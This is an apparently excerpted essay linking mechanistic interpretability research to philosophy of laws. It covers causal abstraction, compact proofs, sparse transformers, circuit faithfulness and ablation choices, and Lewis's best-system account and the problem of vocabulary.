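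$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every such intervention $i$. Here $N_i$ is the complete state of the network after the intervention, $\tau$ translates that state into values of the model's variables, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the model after the corresponding intervention. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the model.

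Trained networks rarely pass such a strict test, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and model give the same output}}{\text{swaps tested}}.$$

If 700 out of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 70%. This accuracy measures faithfulness under interventions. When the base and source inputs are the same, a swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to faithfulness in outputs. Papers still use it, including *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts.

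A causal abstraction can leave out nearly everything about a network and still be exact. Geiger and colleagues (2023) show that every alignment of this kind amounts to three operations: ignoring some activations, grouping others together, and treating some different values as the same. A model of the adding network might ignore thousands of activations unrelated to $S$. As long as every swap matches, the model omits details without getting any case wrong, which Lewis allowed. A model that is 90% accurate gets some cases wrong, so it is closer to Braddon-Mitchell's lossy laws.

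Agreement under intervention can also be measured in several ways. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction leaves open how to compare two states, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. They say that the right choice depends on the situation, since someone concerned with safety may need a perfect match on some inputs and care less about others. An average can hide a rare but serious failure. An earlier proposal used the largest mismatch instead.

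### Why the map counts as part of the system

A short causal model should not count as simple if it fits the network only because the alignment map is so flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that causal abstraction is uninformative when the map can be any function. In its experiments, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The description length of a system therefore has to include the map, or researchers have to restrict the map before they start.

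Asiaee takes the second course. The simplified model keeps some of the network's own activations and replaces the others with constants or simple combinations of the ones it keeps, so nobody has to learn a translation. This also allows a guarantee. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the highest logit and the runner-up in the original network under the swaps, and let $D$ be the average squared distance between its logits and those of the simplified model. Then

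$$\text{IIA} \geq 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}.$$

For example, with a gap of 2 and a $D$ of 0.05, at least 95% of swaps must match. The guarantee is weak when the network's top two answers are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the logits can change which one ranks first.

### Coverage against accuracy in GPT-2 small

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) come closest to running a best-system competition on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, until it was right on all 1,000 possible inputs. They then wrote several causal models, each with one intermediate variable. In some models that variable held one of the three numbers, in others the sum of two, and in one the sum of all three.

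For each model and layer, they used distributed alignment search to find where the network might store the variable. The method learns a set of directions in the residual stream and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them. This limits the map to linear functions.

In the first four layers, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only their total was left. In the layers between, every informative model was partly wrong. Among the models that add two numbers first, the one that adds $x$ and $y$ was the most accurate, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not reached $z$ when it gets to $y$.

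The model whose variable held the complete total was perfectly accurate at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it specifies nothing about the steps between input and output. Like the statement that every coin is identical to itself, it is accurate but uninformative.

Pîslar and colleagues doubted that a middling score means much. If 70% of swaps match, the model might be mostly right or completely misleading. Earlier work had looked for the largest set of inputs on which a model matched perfectly, but a single failed swap was then enough to reject a set. Their own solution was to assign different inputs to different models and leave the remainder to the trivial one. They defined strength as

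$$1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}},$$

so that leaving 250 of the 1,000 inputs unexplained gives a strength of 0.75.

The researchers chose a minimum accuracy and used an algorithm to cover as many inputs as possible without falling below that minimum. For each model, the algorithm ranks inputs by how often swaps with other inputs succeed, then adds them to a group one at a time for as long as the average stays above the minimum. It assigns the largest group to the corresponding model and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

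At layer 7, combinations of models covered more inputs than any single model when the minimum was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. The difference was clearer at layer 10 in a second task, which used 64 true-or-false formulas. When Pîslar and colleagues required a perfect match, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every model covered all inputs.

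These results show a trade-off between strength and accuracy, but neither measure accounts for simplicity. A combined model is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs each part covers. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a division that is easy to state, in which the network uses one method when $x$ is at most 3 and others when it is larger. But their algorithm does not favour such divisions, and it outputs a list of inputs. Assigning each of 64 formulas to one of two models can take 64 bits, as many as a table of all 64 answers. Schrenk's index laws have the same weakness. The combined models are stronger at a given accuracy, but they may not be better systems once the list counts towards their length.

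### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, do include simplicity. They ask which of two competing explanations of a network a researcher should prefer, and collect answers from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- Bayesian accounts value accuracy, which is the probability that an explanation gives to the observed data, and precision, which is how definite its predictions are.
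- Thomas Kuhn's list also includes consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning success on data that nobody had when they formed the explanation.
- Karl Popper required explanations to be falsifiable, and David Deutsch added that they should be hard to vary.
- Carl Hempel's account favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

Precision captures how informative a statement is about each case, which Pîslar and colleagues' measure of strength leaves out. "The total is between 3 and 30" covers all 1,000 sums but gives almost no information about any of them. Lewis's notion of strength depends on both how many cases a system covers and how informative it is about each.

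Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn Deutsch's idea into a score:

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the accuracy of explanation $E$ and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. Adding a clause for one awkward case makes the explanation more accurate but also longer, so the clause is worth adding only if the first effect outweighs the second. The test compares an explanation only with its near neighbours. Lewis's best system has to beat every rival, including ones that look nothing like it, so an explanation could be hard to vary without being the best.

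The score does not specify how to measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The minimality test for circuits is closest to the first, which counts a complicated component the same as a trivial one. Measuring length in bits still requires choosing what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that existing methods look for short descriptions of a network's activations or weights, whereas researchers want a short description of its computation. The paper's own method shortens the description of the weights that matter on each run, which it calls "merely a proxy measure".

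If complexity is in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, the score becomes a familiar quantity with its sign reversed. The minimum description length principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to the work of Jorma Rissanen in 1978, recommends the model $M$ of some data $D$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number of bits needed to recover the data exactly, given the model. An explanation scores high when their sum is small.

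### A worked example in bits

Suppose a network answers yes or no, and two rules describe its answers. The first takes 200 bits to state and differs from the network in 2% of cases. The second takes 1,500 bits and always matches it. To compare them fairly, we need to add to the first rule a list of the cases it gets wrong. The list can leave out the network's answers, because in those cases they are the opposite of the rule's.

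In 1,000 cases there are 20 exceptions. Naming them one at a time would take about 10 bits each, or 200 in all, but would waste bits on the order of the list. It is enough to say which of the possible sets of 20 is the right one, which takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{20} \approx 138 \text{ bits}.$$

In 10,000 cases there are 200 exceptions, and the list takes

$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{200} \approx 1{,}410 \text{ bits}.$$

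| Cases | Lossy rule | List of exceptions | Lossy total | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 138 | 338 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,410 | 1,610 | 1,500 |

The lossy rule is much better for 1,000 cases and slightly worse for 10,000. Stating the number of exceptions would add at most 14 bits, which changes neither result.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score leads to the same verdicts. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the cost of correcting an error that occurs with probability $p$ as at least $-\log p$ bits. With $p = 0.02$ that is about 5.6 bits for each error. Confirming that a case is not an error costs another 0.03 bits, so the average over all cases is

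$$-0.02 \log_2 0.02 - 0.98 \log_2 0.98 \approx 0.141 \text{ bits}.$$

The lossy rule scores about −341 for 1,000 cases and −1,614 for 10,000, while the exact rule scores −1,500 for both. The two rules score the same at roughly 9,200 cases.

The lossy rule is wrong in 2% of cases, however many cases researchers count. The length of each rule is fixed, so its length per case falls as they count more cases, and for a language model the number of cases is practically unlimited. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, which take up roughly 4 billion bits. A list of exceptions for a rule with 2% errors would be longer than that after about 28 billion cases, and there are more than 100 trillion possible inputs of just three tokens. A researcher who counted every input and insisted on recovering every answer would therefore get a shorter description by listing the weights. By this method, a lossy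 rule can be the best system only for a limited set of cases, such as sentences built from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but does not add them up. Researchers know the network exactly and do not have to infer it from noisy data, so Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. In the example, the 200-bit rule is better if the minimum is 98% agreement, and the exact rule is better if it is 99%. The choice no longer depends on the number of cases, but it does depend on the minimum, which the user has to set. Gauderis and colleagues also apply the minimum to each component that the explanation describes, so an explanation that reaches the right output through the wrong steps fails.

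A rule with a stated minimum accuracy also meets Lewis's truth requirement, because "the network gives the rule's answer in at least 98% of these 1,000 cases" is true.

### How far the analogy holds

Physicists have to discover the laws of a world, whereas interpretability researchers already have a complete and exact description of the network in its weights and the program that runs them. The competition between systems still has a point, because the weights, like Lewis's system of all truths, are far from simple. But the weights and the program produce every activation, so something like the rival view that laws govern what happens is correct at the lowest level of a network. A simple rule about the network summarises behaviour that already has a full explanation in other terms. It is therefore more like a generalisation in biology than a law of fundamental physics, and the proposal to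 give each science its own best system suits it better than Lewis's original account.

The facts also differ from Lewis's, which are about what actually happens. He used laws to help explain what would have happened otherwise, but the facts about a network include what would happen under interventions that nobody has carried out. A Humean might object to this, but in practice it is an advantage, because researchers can run experiments on a network that nobody can run on a planet's orbit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers can intervene on a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly.

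The drawback is that researchers have to decide which interventions count, whereas the facts about a world are already settled. They can set activations to values that no input produces, and a rule that holds on every normal run may fail on those values. Geiger, Pîslar and their colleagues use only values that some input produces, which is sensible but still a choice.

Comparing systems requires a body of facts, a set of candidates and a way to rank them, and a single network can supply the facts without the need for a whole world. However, a network is an artefact and only one object. A statement such as "layer 7 of this network adds the first two numbers" covers many runs of the same thing, rather than many things as "all copper coins weigh 3 grams" does, so it seems more like part of a repair manual than a law of nature. Interpretability has so far produced few laws about networks in general.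 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and short of simple governing laws, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit research for having few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

A deeper difference is that, for Lewis, a regularity is a law because it belongs to the best system, so no further fact could make the best system wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead treat the virtues as signs of truth. They hold that a network has learned internal structures that produce its behaviour, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. An explanation could then have the best score and still be mistaken. Suppose the best-scoring model of the adding network predicts 16 for the swap with (4, 9, 5), and the network outputs 15. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would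 take this as evidence that the model's steps differ from the network's. A follower of Lewis who accepts lossy laws would count it as one more exception and keep the model unless covering the exception is worth the extra length.

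## How much faithfulness is lost as explanations get shorter?

Whether an exception is worth covering depends partly on how much length it adds, which researchers can measure. Several experiments have tested how faithful explanations of different lengths are. The best explanations form a Pareto frontier, meaning that none can be made shorter without becoming less faithful, or more faithful without becoming longer. An explanation that is both longer and less faithful than another lies inside the frontier.

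### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured both quantities by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. Each proof guarantees that a network's accuracy on a task is at least some number $b$. It consists of a program $C$, which reads the weights of a network $M$ and outputs a number, and a general argument that this number is never too high:

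$$C(M) \leq \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of the same design}.$$

Running the program on a particular network then gives the guarantee $b = C(M)$. The record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure compactness by the number of arithmetic operations. They measure faithfulness by the tightness of the bound, which is $b$ divided by the network's true accuracy.

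Two such programs are always available. One outputs 0 whatever the weights are, which is a correct bound but a useless one. The other runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. Its bound is exact, but the proof is extremely long and involves no understanding of the network. These programs correspond to the two extreme systems in the best-system account. An explanation makes it possible to write a program between the two. For example, if researchers know that a network ignores the order of its inputs, their program can check one order instead of all of them.

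The program also has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. A proof has to cover the most damaging values the omitted parts could take, so replacing them with average activations or activations from other inputs is not enough. Gross and colleagues call using these worst-case values pessimal ablation. The tightness of the bound therefore measures faithfulness under worst-case interventions, and it can be low even when the explanation is nearly right on typical inputs. A poor explanation leads to a loose bound or a long proof, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

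### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers, which they trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Each network solves the task with a head that attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 42 gets roughly 12 times as much attention as 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers ablated the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, accuracy stayed the same.

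They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives average results for five of them. The last column shows how many free parameters researchers would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
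| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million of them.

The cubic proof relies on the way attention averages the information it copies. For the sequence 17, 42, 8, 23, the program checks simpler sequences such as 17, 42, 17, 23 and 8, 42, 8, 23. Each has the same largest and last numbers as the original, and at most one other number. If the network is right about all the simpler sequences, it is provably right about the original. The work then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power or more.

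The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. It groups all the numbers that are well below the largest one and assumes the worst case for them. If the program can't rule out a mistake in a group, it counts the whole group as wrong, even if the network gets every sequence in it right.

Going from brute force to the cubic proof reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The next step reduces operations by only a factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

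These losses are in what researchers can prove about the networks. The networks output the largest number 99.92% of the time, so the one-line rule "output the largest number" matches their outputs equally often. The sub-cubic proof takes about 2 million operations to establish that the networks are right on 70% of sequences. They are nearly always right on the other 30% too, but proving that would take more computation or a better explanation of how they work.

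### Moving along the frontier and moving it outward

The two sub-cubic proofs in the table take about the same number of operations, but one guarantees twice as much as the other because it uses a refinement that Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff trick".

The program often needs the minimum of a sum whose two terms depend on the same number $y$. Minimizing each term separately takes little compute, but the two minima may occur at different values of $y$, while any real input has only one. Suppose one term rises from 0 to 10 as $y$ increases, while the other falls from 0 to −10 at the same rate. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minima, 0 and −10, gives −10.

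The refinement applies when one of the terms depends heavily on $y$ and only slightly on anything else. The program averages that term over everything except $y$, adds the average to the other term before looking for the minimum, and then accounts for the small remainder separately. In the example, this gives the correct answer of 0. The program is valid for any network of this design, but the bound improves only if some parts of the calculation vary little. The researchers knew that they did from studying the attention head.

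Going from the cubic proof to the better sub-cubic one is a move along the frontier, because the proof gets shorter but guarantees less accuracy. The refinement moves the frontier outward by raising the guarantee while keeping the length about the same. In the weaker result, guaranteed accuracy fell by 65 points, but more than half of that loss came from a crude method rather than from the shortness of the proof. A measured trade-off is therefore an upper bound on the loss that compactness requires, and a better explanation may lower it.

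Gross and colleagues also found some evidence of this among proofs of equal length. Several strategies replace the matrix that determines attention with its single strongest pattern, in which larger numbers receive more attention. Across the 151 networks, the guarantees were tighter where this approximation was more faithful. The relationship was moderate, accounting for about 41% of the variation in the clearest case. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the same method to compare rival explanations of a network.

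The low-rank proof in the table uses an approximation of this kind. It leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the sub-cubic proof but takes more operations and guarantees slightly less. Which proofs lie on the frontier therefore depends on how one measures compactness.

Using a better method seems to matter most when the explanation has to be very short. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares ways of choosing features for circuits in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features are learned units that researchers use in place of neurons because they are easier to interpret. The three best methods differed in fidelity for small circuits but converged at 400 features or more. A circuit that large can include most of the features that matter, so how a method ranks the rest makes little difference.

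### Why small unexplained errors add up

Worst-case guarantees become much harder to obtain as networks grow. Suppose that 100 unexplained parts of a network each move a logit up or down by 0.01. The total change is typically about 0.1 if the directions are random, but 1 if they are all the same. If the right answer leads by 0.5, random changes will almost never cause a mistake, but a proof has to allow for a change of 1 unless someone can explain why the parts don't all push in the same direction.

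Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and a single strong pattern approximates their product well. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation than working out the full product, but the proof then has to assume that the leftover parts combine in the most harmful way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If so, some of a network's reliability has no short explanation, even though it can be observed by running the network.

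*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the method to networks with several layers. A crosscoder is a tool that reconstructs the activations at many layers from one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Earlier compact proofs required researchers to write a new proof by hand for each network and task, whereas this paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the error at layer $l$, then

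$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. With $K_l = 2$ and $\delta_l = 0.01$ at every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer and 10.23 after ten.

The recipe gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, and the paper describes it as not yet practical for large models. Most of the paper's experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case. This would avoid the most pessimistic assumptions, but it would no longer prove that the accuracy is at least $b$.

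The crosscoder experiments also show that explanations can sometimes be made more compact with little loss of faithfulness. The paper measures how much of the input to each neuron comes from its single largest feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, the average share was 30%. A penalty during training raised it to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, so the ordinary crosscoder was far from the best possible trade-off between compactness and accuracy. Further increases did reduce accuracy, and a share of 92% increased the reconstruction error by 25%.

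### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also change the network instead of the explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many neurons.

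For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. Loss is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability, and their usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data, and measured the circuit's size by counting its edges, one for each nonzero weight. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Within each model, reaching a lower loss required more edges.

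The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Unlike the heads in the indirect-object circuit, these parts are small enough for researchers to follow every connection between them. However, they also have 32 edges to the rest of the network that this circuit doesn't use. A circuit for counting nested brackets was less isolated, with 283 edges between its six main channels and the rest of the network.

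*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and explains many of the remaining weights one at a time. It tests each explanation by measuring how much of the weight's ablation effect the explanation accounts for. The same approach doesn't work for dense models.

Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both circuit size and predictions. But they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They also trained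 sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two at each layer, but describe the results as preliminary.

Sparse activations may cost less than sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories and limited how many neurons could be active at once. The loss approximately followed

$$\text{loss} = 1.696 \times W^{-0.038} \times A^{-0.015},$$

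where $W$ is the relative width of the MLPs and $A$ is the number of neurons active in each of them. Reducing $A$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. In the model they studied most closely, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time. They looked for circuits behind its predictions on 15 prompts. In 14 cases, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability that the model gave to its answer, and the median was 12. But each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task.

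Removing weights from an existing network would take much less computation than training a sparse one from the start. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier, then retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of image, Zhang looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the network's own decisions, trimming the circuits so that those from every network were equally faithful. Circuits in the original network contained 15.0% of its nodes on average. After weights were removed by the usual method, that average was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher. The circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. This suggests that Gao and colleagues' result depends on training the network to be sparse from the start, although the two studies also differ in the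 type of network and in how sparse they made it.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

The main result of Gao and colleagues relates a circuit's size to how well it performs a task, which is not quite the same as how closely it matches the network. They also checked that the network performed much worse without the circuit, and acknowledged that stricter tests were necessary. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the study with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. The circuits looked interpretable.

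Drori then applied the same search to a nonsense task. In the real task, the model reads a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" and continues it with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the nonsense task, the correct continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which nothing in the stories would have taught the model. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. By choosing which parts to remove, the search had produced a behaviour that the intact network doesn't have.

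Even circuits for real tasks can work differently from the network they are meant to explain. In the pronoun task, one head in the original model picks out the name by attending strongly to it. In Drori's circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, and the circuit works only because the remaining nodes respond to names and ignore other words. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar problem with another popular tool. In a toy network with known workings, the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs.

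Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size before the next component uses them, may be part of the cause. Removing most of a network shrinks the activations, so the rescaling magnifies what is left, and a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can then have a large effect. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the intact network, circuits with the same loss became much larger. Zhang limited the magnification for the same reason, and found that without the limit, circuits in pruned networks looked too small. Drori concludes that researchers should not simply aim for the best combination of circuit size and task performance, because a search for circuits can improve both by departing from what the network does.

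### How scores depend on the ablation

Drori usually got much smaller circuits by setting the removed activations to zero than by setting them to their averages. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A reply to the post reported the opposite in other experiments.

Miller and colleagues show that this is a general problem. To test a circuit, researchers must choose how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or edges, which values to put in their place, and at which positions in the text. They must also choose whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Seven well-known studies each combined these choices differently. For the indirect-object circuit, scores fell when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with those from another input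 instead of averages, or ablated at every position.

The faithfulness score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives a faithfulness of 90%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gives a higher score for the real circuit.

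The choice of test can also change which circuit is the smallest. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. Its weights came from a compiler that converts a short program into a network, so the researchers knew how it worked. One edge carries information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input preserves this information, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero destroys the information and makes the edge essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had failed to fully recover the supposedly correct circuit because an earlier study had defined it with one kind of ablation and searched for it with another. When the two matched, all three methods recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues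 conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers specify the ablation. A frontier also depends on the ablation, so results from studies that used different tests should not be plotted on the same graph.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of testing circuits for copying text in five models. One keeps only the edges that the search selected. The other keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected edge, including many that are not part of the proposed explanation. The second method raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so when a circuit looks small and accurate, much of its accuracy may come from edges that its reported size does not count.

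General measures of performance can miss damage to a particular circuit. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit remained, but the name-mover heads now favoured the wrong name, and the network chose the right one only 17.7% of the time. Its perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, was 74.6 (lower is better). A network that had lost heads at random scored 140.1, so by this measure it was the more damaged of the two.

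Another reply to Drori's post proposes a stricter test for circuits. Researchers choose the components to keep, and an automatic search ablates whichever of the others would make the circuit perform worst. This stops a circuit from passing just because the removed parts happen to cancel out. The test resembles the pessimal ablation in compact proofs and has a similar weakness, because an unrestricted search can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. The reply therefore recommends that the search use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so that it cannot tailor the noise to each input.

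## Does "simple" depend on the vocabulary used to describe the network?

Researchers measure an explanation's size by counting units such as heads, edges, features or arithmetic operations, so the result depends on what they treat as a single unit. Choosing different units can make a long explanation short, even though the network has not changed. Lewis found the same difficulty in his account of laws, and philosophers' answers to it closely match choices that interpretability researchers must make.

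### The predicate F

Lewis raised the problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Any system of truths, however long, can be reduced to one short axiom, "everything is F", by introducing a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system holds and to nothing in any other world. Lewis measured a system's strength by how many possible worlds it rules out. If F applies only to things in our world, the axiom rules out all the others, and no system could be stronger. It would therefore be the best system, and every true generalisation would be a law, including the one about gold spheres.

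Whether a rule is lossy also depends on its vocabulary, because a new word can hide exceptions. Suppose again that 100 of the 1,000 coins have the wrong weight for their metal. Let "zopper" apply to the copper coins that are not on a list of those 100, and to the zinc coins that are on it. "All zopper coins weigh 3 grams" and "all other coins weigh 2 grams" are then true without exception, and about as short as the original two rules. But the definition of "zopper" has to include the list of exceptions, which takes at least 464 bits.

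Lewis's remedy was to require every system to use only predicates for perfectly natural properties. These are the fundamental properties, whose distribution determines everything else about the world. Lewis thought mass, charge and spin were good candidates, but being F and being zopper are not among them. He took naturalness as a basic notion, without defining it, and justified it by its uses elsewhere in philosophy, such as explaining what makes two things exact duplicates.

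Bas van Fraassen objected that this could separate the laws from science. Suppose that physicists have the best system in natural terms, and then someone finds a simpler and more informative one in other terms. Physicists would welcome it, but on Lewis's account it would not state the laws. Sider replies that the force of the objection depends on how the new terms relate to the natural ones. If they have short definitions in natural terms, anyone can replace each term with its definition, and the system stays nearly as simple. If the definitions are extremely long, Sider doubts that the new terms refer to anything physical, and compares them to "phlogiston".

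### Letting the vocabulary vary

Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender do without natural properties and make laws relative to a chosen set of kinds. Each set has its own best system, so each science can have its own laws. "Everything is F" is a law relative to F, but scientists don't care about F. Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, objects that this does not explain how scientists who use different kinds could settle whose theory is better. Sider objects that causation depends on laws, so it would become relative too, and relative to some sets of properties there would be no laws or causes.

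Sider's worry is less serious for a network, because the weights determine what any intervention would do, whichever units researchers use to describe the network. Wheeler's worry still applies. If one team finds a small circuit made of neurons and another finds one made of learned features, each team has the better explanation relative to its own units.

Loewer (2007), in *Laws and Natural Properties*, evaluates vocabularies together with theories. Each candidate is a package of a language and a true theory stated in it, and the best package determines both the laws and the properties that matter to science. Loewer rejects the theory "everything is F" because scientists could learn nothing from it. They must be able to extract a theory's information, and that information must concern matters of interest to present science or to whatever science develops into.

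Sider shows how much depends on such restrictions. If entrants may interpret their predicates however they like, they can make any theory that could be true of 1,000 objects true of the coins, whatever it was originally about. An entrant imagines an arrangement of 1,000 objects that makes the theory true, pairs each object with a coin, and applies each predicate to the coins whose paired objects it described. The entrant can also give the predicates meanings that make the theory false in every other possible world, so it becomes as strong as any theory can be. The theory's sentences haven't changed, so it is exactly as simple as before, and a reinterpreted copy of a sensible package will therefore always beat the original.

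One repair is to measure strength by what a theory implies about a fixed subject, such as the positions of visible objects. The theory then needs bridge laws to connect its own terms to that subject. If we can choose any bridge laws and their length does not count, we can write every fact about visible objects into them, and any theory will score the maximum for strength. Counting their length prevents this, but Sider still finds the result too close to instrumentalism, because the laws would depend only on the visible facts and on how many things exist. An alignment map connects a causal model to a network much as bridge laws connect a theory to visible objects, and an unrestricted map creates the same problem.

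### Counting the cost of translation

Wheeler proposes to measure simplicity by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(S)$ of a string $S$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a computer $U$ print $S$ and stop. It depends on the computer's programming language, but only up to a constant:

$$|K_{U_1}(S) - K_{U_2}(S)| \leq c \quad \text{for every } S.$$

Here $c$ is the length of a program that translates between the two languages. If $c$ is 10,000 bits, the choice of language matters a lot for a 5,000-bit description but hardly at all for a billion-bit one.

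Wheeler acknowledges that this does not get rid of F. The constant is different for each pair of languages. Anyone can design a language in which a single command prints the whole history of a finite world, and the constant for that language is enormous.

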